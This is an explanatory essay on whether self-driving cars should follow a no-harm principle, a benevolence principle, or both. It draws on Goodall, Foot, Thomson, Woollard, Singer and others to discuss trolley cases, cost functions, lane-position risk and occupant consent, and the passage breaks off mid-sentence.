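# No-harm and benevolence as design principles for self-driving cars

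## What the two principles ask of a car

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate, without relying on a person to watch the road. Its designers can hold it to a no-harm principle, under which the car must not cause harm, or impose unreasonable risk, through its own driving. They can also add a benevolence principle, under which the car should protect or benefit people whose danger or need it did not create. Most of the time the two principles lead to the same driving, since a car that keeps its distance and stops at crossings satisfies both. They differ when somebody else's mistake endangers a third person and the car could help.

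Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, described such a case in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (2014). A self-driving car has stopped for a pedestrian on a crosswalk, and a distracted driver is approaching from behind at 30 miles per hour. The car's sensors cover the road behind as well as ahead, so its software can work out that a collision is coming and that the next lane is free. If the car moves into that lane, it avoids the collision but leaves the pedestrian in the distracted driver's path. Even if he looks up and brakes, he needs 40 feet to stop on a dry road and may still hit the pedestrian. If the car stays where it is, it may absorb much of the impact and protect the pedestrian, but its own occupants will be in a 30 mph collision. Goodall grants that such a collision is dangerous, but it is far safer inside a modern car than outside one.

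The no-harm principle permits the car to move, because the distracted driver created the danger and a careful change into an empty lane endangers nobody by itself. It also permits the car to stay, because the danger to the occupant (the person riding in the car) comes from that same driver. On a narrow reading, then, the principle does not settle what the car should do. Another part of the software would decide, presumably the ordinary crash-avoidance routine, which would move the car out of the way. Someone could object that by pulling away the car removes the pedestrian's shield and so helps to cause the injury. Moral philosophers have argued at length over whether that counts as doing harm or allowing it.

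The benevolence principle gives the car a reason to stay, because the pedestrian's danger now counts no matter who created it. But the car did not create the occupant's danger either, so the principle also gives it a reason to move. Designers who adopt the principle therefore need a way to weigh a probable neck injury against a possible death. In this case the possible death far outweighs the neck injury, but that might change if the approaching vehicle were a heavy truck and the occupant were frail.

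Goodall next asks whether the rule changes if the car is empty. Under the benevolence principle it changes a good deal, because nobody inside can get hurt and staying would mostly cause vehicle damage. The distracted driver would still be in the crash, though, running into a stationary car. The no-harm principle still allows the empty car to leave.

His last variation is the hardest. The car starts in the adjacent lane and could block the oncoming vehicle's path, and the question is whether it must, or even may, do so. In the original case, the car only had to stay still to protect the pedestrian. Here it would have to drive into another vehicle's way and cause a collision it would otherwise have no part in. That might injure the distracted driver and the car's own occupant, which the no-harm principle, read strictly, forbids. The benevolence principle may still favour blocking if the pedestrian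 stands to lose enough. The two principles therefore conflict outright only in this variation. In the original case, benevolence settles a question that the no-harm principle leaves open, and it requires much less of the car than hitting one stranger to save another.

### Non-maleficence and beneficence

Medical ethics has worked with the same two ideas for decades, under the names non-maleficence and beneficence. The Belmont Report of 1978, the moral framework for research on human subjects in the United States, listed "do no harm" as a rule under the single principle of beneficence. A year later, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made non-maleficence a separate principle in their *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. They reasoned, in a passage quoted in *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, that our duties not to injure people are distinct from our duties to benefit them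 and more stringent. *Beyond Primum Non Nocere* notes that the philosopher William Frankena kept both kinds of duty under beneficence but ranked not inflicting harm ahead of preventing or removing it. The disagreement is largely about classification, since both sides put not harming first.

According to *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rules of non-maleficence are prohibitions that people must follow impartially, and they can justify laws. Rules of beneficence require positive action, do not always demand impartiality, and rarely justify punishing someone who fails to act. For a self-driving car, this would mean that it must avoid running people down, whoever they are, but need not come to everyone's rescue.

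The same entry distinguishes beneficence, which refers to actions and rules, from benevolence, the character trait of being inclined to act for the good of others. Strictly speaking, a rule about what a car's software does is a rule of beneficence. The term "benevolence principle" is looser and should not be taken to imply that the car has good intentions.

How much the principle requires depends on how one limits it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an influential formula that makes helping obligatory when a person stands to lose something basic, the help is necessary and likely to work, the helper faces no significant risk or cost, and the benefit outweighs any remaining burden. In Goodall's case the pedestrian's life is at stake, and staying put has a fair chance of saving it. The condition on risk is doubtful because a 30 mph collision is a significant risk to an occupant.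 On this formula, an occupied car would therefore have no obligation to stay, while an empty one might. The formula also assumes that the person who chooses to help bears the burden, but with a car the designers choose and the occupant suffers the sore neck or more serious injury.

The no-harm principle needs limits too. Taken literally, it would keep a car parked, because driving always puts someone at risk. In a companion chapter, *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014), Goodall points out that a passenger car takes about three seconds to stop from 100 km/h, and that no system can predict with certainty what everyone nearby will do in that time. Medicine has the same problem, since surgeons have to cut their patients. *Beyond Primum Non Nocere* explains that, for Beauchamp and Childress, the working standard is due care, which allows a doctor to impose some harm in competently pursuing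 a proportionate good. The words "unreasonable risk" set the equivalent limit in the rule for cars.

Writers on technology have since borrowed the medical principles. *An Ethical Framework for the Design, Development, Implementation, and Assessment of Drones* (Cawthorne and Robbins-van Wynsberghe, 2020) applies them to drones in public healthcare. It cites the view of Luciano Floridi and colleagues that "do good" and "do no harm" seem equivalent but are not. Yet under non-maleficence it also mentions an obligation "to prevent harm or risks that do not originate in the experiment", which counts as benevolence in the terms used for cars above. Because authors draw the boundary between the two principles differently, a document that endorses non-maleficence may require a car to do more than avoid causing crashes.

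The fullest statement of the two principles for road vehicles comes from a European Commission expert group. In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) interpret non-maleficence as a requirement that automated cars not increase the risk of harm to road users compared with manual driving. This requirement applies to the technology as a whole, so a fleet could meet it even if one of its cars knocked somebody down through a careless turn. It therefore does not replace a rule about individual manoeuvres. They interpret beneficence as a requirement that automated vehicles contribute to people's welfare, as long as this is consistent with non-maleficence.

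### Asimov's First Law

Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from his 1942 story "Runaround", combines both principles. A robot "may not injure a human being", and it may not "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The first part is a no-harm principle, and the second is a very demanding benevolence principle, which requires the robot to prevent harm even when doing so is burdensome or somebody else created the danger.

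Asimov later imagined what would happen if engineers dropped the second half of the law. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), scientists work near radiation that people can safely tolerate for a while but that quickly wrecks robots. The robots keep rushing in to rescue people who are in no danger, and destroy themselves doing it. So the manufacturer builds a few robots whose law only bans injuring people. The story's robot psychologist realizes that this law would allow a robot to let go of a heavy weight above a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then not catch it.

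Both problems have counterparts on the road. The needless rescues correspond to false alarms, in which a car intervenes to protect someone who was in no real danger. The weight corresponds to a car that heads for a pedestrian with plenty of room to brake and then does not brake. The no-harm principle as worded for cars forbids this, because the car's own driving created the danger and failing to brake lets it continue. A car can therefore breach the principle by doing nothing, and when it stops for a child in its path, it is avoiding harm rather than acting benevolently.

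Asimov's First Law also shows that a rule can go badly wrong when a machine applies it literally. Goodall observes that a car following the law might not brake before a collision, because hard braking would first injure its occupants with whiplash.

### Three meanings of doing good

People who want a car to "do good" may mean quite different things, and an argument for one meaning does not necessarily support the others.

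The two principles may mean harm minimisation, which is choosing the option with the least total expected harm, whoever suffers it and whoever caused the danger. This is the idea behind the well-known puzzles in which a car must hit one person or another. Goodall writes that when a crash is unavoidable, software could use models of crash severity to find the safest alternative. He also shows that if only total injury counts, the car might consistently steer into an SUV rather than a sedan, because the SUV is the better match in a collision, or into a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without. Bonnefon and colleagues regard such dilemmas as rare, and as neither the only nor the most urgent ethical issue in automated vehicle safety.

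A protective intervention is a manoeuvre or other action that shields someone from a danger the car did not create. The simplest example is the stopped car that holds its place, if holding still counts as a manoeuvre. The car has a harmless way out for itself, and the question is whether it should take it. The choice between no-harm and benevolence is mainly about cases like this.

Self-driving cars can also bring wider benefits, such as letting another driver merge, smoothing traffic, or giving people who cannot drive a way to get about. Most of what Bonnefon and colleagues list under beneficence is of this sort: better mobility, including for people with special needs, and a more sustainable transport system. They do not ask cars to accept a collision to protect pedestrians. Beneficence has the same two strands in medical ethics, where the summary of Beauchamp and Childress in *The principle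 of respect for autonomy* lists preventing and removing harm separately from promoting good.

Some behaviour is hard to assign to one principle or the other. Goodall gives the example of a driver who crosses the centre line to leave a cyclist more room, and treats it as an ethical decision because it shifts risk from one person to another. Leaving a decent gap belongs mostly to the no-harm principle, even though it looks like courtesy, because the passing car is what endangers the cyclist.

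### Where a principle could enter the software

What it would take to build either principle into a car depends on how the car chooses its path. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules. Perception uses sensor data to detect and classify objects and estimate their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning produces a path for the car, and control turns that path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

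The planning stage is the obvious place to apply a principle. Planners commonly compare possible paths and choose the one with the lowest "cost", a score that the designers define. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists distance, passenger comfort, safety, energy use and the probability of a collision among the factors in this score. A newer planner, in *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026), considers only paths the car can physically follow. It estimates a score for each path at each moment under several possible futures, adds these up with an allowance for risk, and, after some refinement, selects the path with the lowest total.

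A simplified score for Goodall's case could look like this:

cost of a path = harm in the car's own collisions + k × harm in other people's collisions

The number k is the weight the designers give to people the car is not going to touch. Suppose, with invented figures, that a neck injury scores 1 for harm and a death scores 1,000. If the car stays put, its occupant almost certainly suffers a neck injury, for a harm score of 1 (leaving the distracted driver's injuries aside). If it moves away, it avoids the collision, but there is, say, a 20 per cent chance that the pedestrian dies, for a harm score of 200 × k. If k is zero, moving scores 0 and the car moves. If k is above 0.005, staying has the lower score and the car stays, so a very small concern for outsiders is enough to reverse the decision when the possible harms are this unequal.

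However, the sum does not account for who causes the collision. If the car were in the adjacent lane and the figures were the same, driving into the oncoming vehicle's path would score best, just as staying put did. Designers who want the no-harm principle to always hold would have to rule out such paths before scoring, then use benevolence to choose among the rest.

To compute the term with k, the software must also forecast a collision between two other parties and how that collision would go if the car were no longer in the way. This is a larger task than forecasting whether somebody will hit the car itself.

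In many recent systems, no engineer writes the score by hand. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* contrasts the classical chain with end-to-end designs. These train the stages jointly, so the car's behavior depends more on its training than on any single line of code. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a large learned model. Its inputs include camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data, and its outputs include both driving actions and predictions about other road users (Tsui, 2026, *ML at Waymo*). Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also describes a "Critic" that evaluates driving, feedback signals for training, and a separate safety check that runs while the car is driving. A designer could put a principle into any of these. The safety check seems the natural place for a prohibition such as the no-harm principle, but a car would have to learn the habit of protecting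 strangers during training, from examples or rewards that someone chose for that purpose.

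## Whether the difference between causing and allowing harm applies to a car

Designers who want to forbid a car from causing harm need to know when it causes harm and when it only fails to prevent it. Philosophers call this the distinction between doing and allowing. For people, the distinction seems easy to draw at first, because we look at whether somebody acted or stood by. It is harder to draw for a self-driving car, because the car is usually already moving when a danger appears and its engineers decided long before how it would respond. Continuing and swerving can therefore look like two outputs of the same program.

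### The driver and the bystander

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track he enters will die. Foot thought we would say without hesitation that he should steer towards the one man. She compared the driver with a judge who can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. The judge would also exchange one life for five, but most people are appalled by the idea of framing the man.

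Foot explained the difference by the duties involved. Negative duties are obligations to refrain from things such as killing or robbing, while positive duties are obligations to do things for people, such as looking after one's children. Foot extended the second term to cover acts of charity. The tram driver faces two negative duties, because he will injure somebody on either track, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to break a negative duty to fulfil a positive one. Foot held that negative duties are generally stricter, and pointed out that a parent may not commit murder even to feed starving children. She did not claim that it is always wrong to injure one person to help others, no matter how many.

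In Foot's account, allowing harm requires a sequence of events already under way and somebody who could intervene but does not. She noted that an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance rather than allowing someone else to spoil it. A car that does nothing can likewise cause harm rather than allow it.

Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) added a bystander. The brakes fail, the driver faints, and the bystander finds a switch that would turn the trolley towards the single workman. If the bystander leaves the switch alone, the five die but he has not killed them, whereas a conscious driver who leaves the controls alone does kill them, because he drives his trolley into them. Thomson observed that his driving into them would consist in "just sitting there, doing nothing". She was still confident that he kills the five, but admitted that it is not easy to say exactly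 what makes this so.

She did mention two differences between the men. The trolley company has made the driver responsible for the safety of his passengers and of anyone the trolley might hit, and he is driving the vehicle that hits the five. A self-driving car heading for a pedestrian resembles the driver fairly closely in both respects, because the company that operates it has handed the driving to the software and the car itself will strike the pedestrian.

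When two other road users are about to collide, the car resembles the bystander, though it can change roles within seconds. A stopped car that shields a pedestrian from a distracted driver is harder to classify, because pulling away is a movement but it is the other driver who would hit the pedestrian. Foot recognised a second kind of allowing, in which someone removes an obstacle to a train of events, such as by pulling out a plug and letting water flow. The departing car fits this description, but Foot set such cases aside without analysing them.

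Thomson also thought in 1985 that the bystander may throw the switch, even though he would kill one person by doing so and would only let five die by doing nothing. If she was right, a rule against ever causing harm is too strict even for bystanders. But she reconsidered the problem years later in "Turning the Trolley", according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 51 Chapter Summary*.

### Doing harm through a car

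In *The New Trolley Problem* (2023), the philosopher Fiona Woollard asks whether the distinction between causing and allowing harm still applies when a machine replaces the human driver. Woollard begins with Bob, who has a poisonous snakebite and must reach hospital quickly to survive. In one version, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob can clear it only by pushing it down a slope onto Victor, who is trapped below. In another, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but the delay would kill him. Most people think Bob may not push the boulder but may drive on, although in both versions he can survive only if Victor dies.

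On Woollard's account, an agent does harm when an unbroken chain of "substantial" facts connects the agent's behaviour to the injury, as when Bob pushes the boulder and it rolls into Victor. In the second version, Bob is connected to the death only by the fact that his car was not in the way, which is a background condition rather than a link in the chain. The stopped car that pulls away from the crosswalk looks more like this second version, because the only shield it removes is itself. Leaving would then be a case of allowing harm, though a critic could reply that the stopped car was already protecting the pedestrian, while Bob's car never protected Victor.

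Woollard thinks the distinction matters because our bodies and possessions belong to us. They would not really belong to us if others were allowed to damage them whenever that did more good than harm, or if we had to use them to help anybody who needed them more. We therefore need protection from being harmed and some freedom not to help.

The first of these protections seems to apply to a pedestrian whatever is about to hit him. But lightning does not violate anybody's rights, so it matters whether a self-driving car is more like a driver or more like lightning. In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, a short essay for the Justice Everywhere blog, Woollard tests this with a car taking a passenger to hospital along a very narrow road, where a pedestrian is trapped ahead. The passenger will die from the delay if the car stops, but the car will crush the pedestrian if it continues.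 The car clearly has to stop, and since one person dies either way, the number of deaths cannot explain why. Woollard concludes that there must be some constraint against self-driving cars doing harm, but that its precise form is unsettled.

### The car, its maker or its occupant

One unsettled question is who does the harm, and the car is one candidate. Woollard reports that Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argue that a car cannot be an agent. In their view, agents act for reasons, which requires beliefs or desires, and these require consciousness, which such machines lack. They consider autonomous machines more like earthquakes than people. Christian List disagrees, arguing that a car could have beliefs and goals in the way a company can, and that engineers could feasibly design one to make moral judgements.

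If the car is not an agent, its behaviour might still count as something a person does. The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed that we do harm through an object when we control it and intend its harmful action. Woollard finds this both too broad and too narrow. Someone who could easily block a log rolling towards an enemy, but lets it roll in the hope that it will hit, has allowed the injury rather than inflicted it. A driver who is too frightened to steer as the car skids towards a pedestrian intends no harm, but we still say that the driver hit the pedestrian, because we treat an ordinary car as an extension of the driver's body.

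Nobody controls a self-driving car as a driver controls an ordinary one. The occupant chose the destination but did not steer, and the engineers who designed how the car steers were not there and did not choose the particular trip or pedestrian. Companies have also differed on whether to accept responsibility for crashes. Sven Nyholm (2018) contrasts Google, which accepted responsibility after an early crash, with Tesla, which did not after a man died when his car, in "autopilot mode", hit a truck its sensors had missed. Accepting responsibility does not settle who caused the harm, since a parent may pay for a window that a child broke.

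Woollard suggests that there may be no single correct answer to discover. We may need a convention that assigns the car's behaviour to someone as their action, or one that treats the car itself as an agent for this purpose. The rule that a car's behaviour counts as its driver's action may also rest partly on convention, and it is still binding. Engineers can make "do not run people over" a firm requirement before philosophers and courts agree on who would be the wrongdoer if the car broke it.

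Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, reach a similar position by denying that the car is a moral agent. They argue that a computer cannot deliberate about right and wrong because it runs algorithms on data whose meaning it does not understand. They call the car a "spontaneously acting machine", meaning one whose actions are started by its own program instead of a user's command. They give the example of a coffee machine that decides by itself whom to serve, and turns out to serve young men but never old women. The machine has no concept of age or sex, but its owners still have to correct it.

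The claim about understanding is open to dispute, particularly as AI systems improve, but the coffee machine example doesn't depend on it. People can judge and restrict what a machine does without holding the machine accountable. Evans and colleagues therefore want designers to build a machine that never harms anyone or, failing that, harms as little as possible. The fallback creates a problem, because a car that only has to keep harm low might hit one person to prevent another driver from hitting two, which the distinction between causing and allowing harm was meant to rule out.

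### Keeling's reply to "just avoid harm"

Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez wrote that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm and that trolley dilemmas will not help cars achieve it. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019), Geoff Keeling grants that such dilemmas are no use as a programming tool, but he objects to the idea that harm is the only thing that makes an action right or wrong. If it were, a surgeon ought to kill one patient and use the organs to save five. Nearly everyone rejects this, so something besides the amount of harm must matter.

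In Keeling's driving example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can brake, in which case the motorcyclist will slide into the pedestrians and kill them, or it can accelerate into him, killing him but saving the crowd. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, because requiring it to kill would be too demanding. But if harm were all that mattered, the car would have to hit the motorcyclist. As a reply to the three researchers, this is a little unfair, because a "main safety goal" need not be the only moral consideration. The example works well against a designer whose only aim is to minimise total harm.

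Woollard accepts that the motorcyclist's case is special but questions whether requiring the car to help is "demanding". If the car is empty, it is unclear who bears the demand. A car does not own its body as a person does, and its programmers have to choose some response anyway, so telling them to make the car intervene is no more demanding than telling them to make it brake. This removes one objection to requiring help, but Woollard sets aside whether the car may kill the motorcyclist at all.

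Now suppose the car has a passenger and could save the crowd by putting itself in the way without killing the motorcyclist. A human driver who did this would be choosing to take a risk, but the passenger would be carried into danger without choosing it, at least at that moment. On Woollard's analysis, the passenger's complaint would be that someone else is exposing him to harm in order to help others, not that morality asks too much of him. His position would be much like that of a person pushed in front of a trolley to save others.

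A more practical objection to trolley cases is that their outcomes are certain, while the outcomes of real crashes are not. Keeling answers with standard decision theory, in which the car weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the action with the highest total. Trolley cases help to decide what those values should depend on, which can include whether the car killed someone or let someone die.

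For illustration, suppose a death the car causes scores −1,000 and a death it allows scores −100. The software is 90 per cent sure that the motorcyclist would slide into three pedestrians and kill them all. Braking then scores 0.9 × 3 × −100, or −270, while hitting the motorcyclist scores −1,000 (ignoring what happens to him if the car brakes), so the car brakes. If every death scored −1,000, braking would score −2,700 and the car would hit him. With twelve pedestrians, braking scores −1,080 even under the original weights, and the car accelerates into the motorcyclist despite the heavier penalty for causing death. An absolute rule against causing death would therefore have to be applied before the scoring.

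### Small risks in ordinary driving

Evans and colleagues assume that a car can satisfy everybody's claim to safety at once in normal conditions, so hard choices arise only in abnormal ones, such as an unavoidable collision. Goodall (2016) gives reasons to doubt this in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*. Every choice of lane position, following distance and distance from pedestrians carries some risk of a crash. Human drivers make these choices by habit. When software makes them for many cars, any imbalance in the risks will eventually lead to actual crashes.

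*Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) describes the statistical trolley problem. A self-driving car is in a middle lane with a truck on one side and a cyclist on the other, and the more room it gives one, the less it gives the other. Co-author Iyad Rahwan makes the same point about overtaking in Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem*.

The following figures, again invented, show how the choice might look to an engineer. They give the expected number of serious injuries for every 100 million times a car passes between a truck and a cyclist.

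| Position in the lane | Injured occupants | Injured cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the truck | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Centre | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Close to the cyclist | 1 | 4 | 5 |

A car that minimises total harm would drive close to the cyclist. This doubles the cyclist's risk compared with driving in the centre of the lane, although the increase on any single pass is only two in 100 million. Over a billion passes, 20 more cyclists and 30 fewer occupants would be injured. Driving in the centre is no more neutral, since the car has to be somewhere in the lane and the centre also divides the risk between cyclists and occupants in a particular way.

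The difference between causing and allowing harm still applies. All the injuries in the table come from the car's own driving, so they count as harm the car causes, whereas a crash between the truck and the cyclist alone might not. The example also shows why the no-harm principle is limited to unreasonable risk, since a ban on all risk would forbid all three positions. A strict ban can also increase harm. Goodall describes a car programmed to avoid hitting other vehicles. It might accelerate for a 1 per cent chance of escaping a collision, even though braking would have made the collision much milder.

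Some risks are unreasonable because they are easy to avoid. If the car could drop back for a few seconds and pass the cyclist after the truck had gone, squeezing between the two would be hard to defend, whatever the car's position in the lane. Evans and colleagues mention longer following distances and lower speeds around cyclists as suitable precautions. Even after the car has taken the easy precautions, some risk remains, and somebody has to bear it.

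Comparing the total harm caused by self-driving cars and human drivers leaves open who is harmed. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) quotes the German ethics code for automated vehicles, which makes licensing conditional on causing less harm than human drivers. Awad and colleagues suppose that conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Program A would kill 15 passengers and five cyclists, while program B would kill one passenger and 19 cyclists. Both programs pass the test, since each cuts total deaths from 100 to 20 and neither makes passengers or cyclists worse off. But program B saves only one of the 20 cyclists, and cyclists might reasonably ask why nearly all the benefit went to people in cars.

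Goodall illustrates this problem of fairness with a 2014 patent by Dolgov and Urmson. It describes a car that travels between a large truck and a small car and shifts towards the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less damage. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, though nobody would have asked either group. Goodall thinks this may be legal but seems unfair, and that the public might accept it if the company openly explained how and why its software divides the risk this way.

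Goodall also warns against treating a small risk to many people as equivalent to a near-certain death. The US Department of Transportation's figure of $9.4 million for preventing a fatality is a guide to spending on safety, and does not make it acceptable to kill someone by paying that sum. He suggests that the weight given to a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. A car following this suggestion could still trade off tiny risks when choosing its position in a lane, but would treat a path almost certain to kill someone as nearly forbidden.

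## Arguments for and against making cars protect others

A ban on unreasonable risk limits how closely a self-driving car may pass a cyclist, but it doesn't cover helping the cyclist when another vehicle endangers them. People who want cars to help usually begin with what we expect of one another in an emergency. Their opponents ask whom the help might hurt and how the car can detect that anyone needs it.

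### Easy rescue

The best-known argument for a duty to help comes from the philosopher Peter Singer. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), he wrote that someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter very little next to a death. He was applying a wider principle that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of "comparable moral importance". A weaker version requires us to prevent something very bad only when we would sacrifice nothing morally significant.

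A car is sometimes in much the same position as the person at the pond. Suppose it is waiting at a junction when its sensors detect a child running into the path of a van. Sounding the horn requires almost no sacrifice, so on either version the designers should have the car do it. The versions differ in Goodall's crosswalk case, where a stopped car shields a pedestrian from a distracted driver. A neck injury to the occupant is morally significant, so the weaker version does not require the car to stay. The stronger version does, provided the occupant risks nothing worse.

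Someone could reply that our only duty is to do no harm, and that helping is generous but never obligatory. *Peter Singer, Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, a commentary on the essay, grants that this fits common views about charity but holds that Singer's example of a child drowning in a pond refutes it. The view is easier to defend as a claim about law. Melkevik (2018), in *Against Samaritan Laws*, opposes punishing people who fail to carry out easy rescues, and a reader could agree and still think that a bystander who let the child drown behaved terribly.

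Singer's principle also excuses us from helping when helping would require "doing something that is wrong in itself". If running down a bystander is wrong in itself, the principle does not require a car to run down one person to save two. Easy rescue therefore supports protective intervention but not harm minimisation.

The more serious difficulty is that the duty has no obvious end. Singer argued that neither distance nor the presence of other potential helpers reduces it, and he accepted that we ought to work full time to relieve the suffering in the world. A car under the same duty might never finish a trip, because there is always another cyclist on an unlit road whom it could protect by following with its headlights on. Singer answered that an uncomfortable conclusion may show a fault in our ordinary standards rather than in his argument. That is a reasonable philosophical reply, but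 engineers still need a rule for when the car may stop helping and continue its trip.

Designers could agree with Singer that we should rescue the child in the pond without accepting everything he concluded from it. They could limit the duty to emergencies that the car detects on its way and actions that take a few seconds. These limits are somewhat arbitrary, but so are speed limits. Singer discussed the view, which he found in Sidgwick and Urmson, that people will ignore a moral code entirely if it is too demanding. Software will not ignore its rules for that reason, but customers may refuse to buy the car.

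Goodall considers limiting the duty to help according to what the car and its passengers stand to lose. The car would have to help when that loss is comparable to what the person in need stands to lose. Designers must balance this duty against the passengers' own right to well-being, which includes a right to get out of the distracted driver's way. Goodall cites the philosopher Per Bauhn's point that nobody has defined these rights precisely, and he finds it unclear what makes a loss "comparable". He thinks the maximum risk to a passenger should probably be somewhat lower than the risk to the pedestrian, but he cannot say how much lower.

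Software needs a number for the word that a person can leave vague. Suppose, with invented figures, that staying put gives the occupant a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying and spares the pedestrian a 1 in 5 chance. Under nearly any reading of the test, the car should stay. If the occupant's chance of dying were 1 in 10, reasonable people would disagree, and the test would not settle the disagreement. A rule of minimising harm would give an answer, but Goodall points out that the car would then stay even if the impact left its passenger quadriplegic, which he expects most people to reject.

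### A car with nobody inside

Harms are much easier to compare when the vehicle has no occupant. In Popular Science's *This self-driving grocery delivery car will sacrifice itself to save pedestrians*, Nuro co-founder Dave Ferguson said that if the company's small delivery vehicle had to hit either a person or a tree, "we will always drive into the tree", or even into a parked car. Nuro designed the front end to collapse and absorb energy. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, reasoned similarly about equipment in *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle*. It let Nuro omit a standard windshield from a later model, partly because the vehicle would have no occupants for the glass to protect.

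Ferguson's example falls under the no-harm principle because Nuro's own vehicle would otherwise hit the person. But the reasoning extends to dangers that others create. If a company should sacrifice a vehicle and some groceries to avoid killing a pedestrian, it seems odd not to make the same sacrifice to stop a distracted driver from killing one. Even the weaker version of Singer's principle would require this if the company loses only property.

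Using an empty self-driving vehicle to protect someone often puts other people at risk. The distracted driver would hit the empty vehicle, and the one Ferguson described weighs about 1,500 pounds. Somebody may be asleep in the parked car. A sudden move to shield one person can also startle a cyclist whom the vehicle was not trying to avoid. Designers can reply that they would count these risks as they would in any other manoeuvre, and that an empty vehicle still has one less person to endanger. This reply makes a strong case for holding position, but a weaker one for driving into another vehicle's path, because that could hurt a driver who might otherwise not have crashed.

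Empty vehicles are also only part of the traffic. Since its 2018 post *Delivering Safety*, Nuro has shifted from delivery robots to licensing its software and to robotaxis, according to headlines on the company's website. A robotaxi is empty between fares, so it might reasonably protect strangers more readily on its way to a passenger than after picking one up.

### What occupants have agreed to

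A passenger may object that he never agreed to be sacrificed for others. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, imagines a car on a narrow cliff road meeting a school bus that is partly in its lane. If the car brakes and hits the bus, each of the 30 people involved has a one in three chance of dying, which makes ten expected deaths. If the car drives off the cliff, only its occupant dies. Lin accepts that the occupant might choose the cliff if he were driving, but thinks it is different for a machine to choose it without his consent, or without his even knowing that it could. Lin calls the sacrifice "perhaps noble if voluntary, but criminal if not".

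In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović makes a similar complaint in Kant's terms. We use a delivery driver as a means of getting a pizza, but he agrees to this and earns a wage. A state that ordered every car to save the greatest number would sacrifice some people without their agreement, and so treat them merely as means. Bracanović denies that a referendum could justify this, because majorities can be morally mistaken.

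It is less clear that a protective car uses its passenger as a means. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* describes an empty car that has gone out of control and will hit five pedestrians unless a second car, with one passenger, drives into it. The article likens this to pushing a large person off a bridge to stop a train. But the large person's body stops the train, whereas the second car would stop the empty car just as well without its passenger. The danger to the passenger is therefore a side effect of the rescue, though he could still fairly say that he never agreed to it.

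One remedy is for companies to explain in advance, as Lin recommends, that self-sacrifice may be a deliberate feature. A passenger who gets in knowing that the car will hold its place in a low-speed collision has agreed to this in roughly the way he has agreed to hard braking. Bracanović also allows for consent that we can reasonably presume. Most people would probably accept a stiff neck to save a child's life, but we cannot presume that they would accept being driven off a cliff. Respondents in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) disapproved of rules that would force cars to serve the greater good even when this harms their passengers. Advance notice also does little for a child in the back seat or for anyone who has no other way to travel.

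Another answer is that occupants owe something to the people around them. Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, argues that people who choose to ride in vehicles put others in serious danger for their own benefit, while pedestrians pose no such danger just by using the road, so riders should bear more of the risk where possible. In one case, a bus swerves around an animal into a self-driving car's lane on a cliff road. If the car continues, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the bus driver will lose control while swerving back and that all 31 people on board will die. If the car steers into the cliff wall, its occupant has a 10 per cent chance of dying and the bus will almost certainly be safe. Continuing therefore leads to about 28 expected deaths, compared with fewer than one if the car steers into the wall.

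Berkey's argument works best for pedestrians and cyclists. The people on the bus also chose to ride in a vehicle, so the occupant's greater duty towards them needs another basis. Berkey appeals to wealth, arguing that early self-driving cars will mostly carry richer people, who should not get to pass the dangers of the road on to people who cannot afford such cars. If everyone could afford them, Berkey would allow the cars to favour their occupants to some extent, since the occupants would have chosen the safer kind of vehicle. A critic could add that contributing to the general danger of traffic does not make anyone responsible for this particular bus. That seems right, and it is a reason to limit the risk an occupant must bear, but it hardly justifies refusing every risk.

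Goodall reports a proposal by Sandberg and Bradshaw-Martin that a car should act as its owner's moral proxy, following principles the owner selects. Goodall doubts that this would produce much real choice, because people tend to keep the default settings, as they do with retirement plans. The owner's choice also wouldn't amount to a passenger's consent.

### Everyone's risk in advance

Perhaps occupants would have reason to agree if they judged a policy as a whole rather than by the one occasion on which it hurts them. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, reason this way about whether to introduce self-driving cars at all. They were responding to Lin's worry that if such cars halved US road deaths, they might save 20,000 people a year but also be implicated in 4,000 deaths that would not otherwise have happened. Society would then seem to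 be trading some people's lives for others'.

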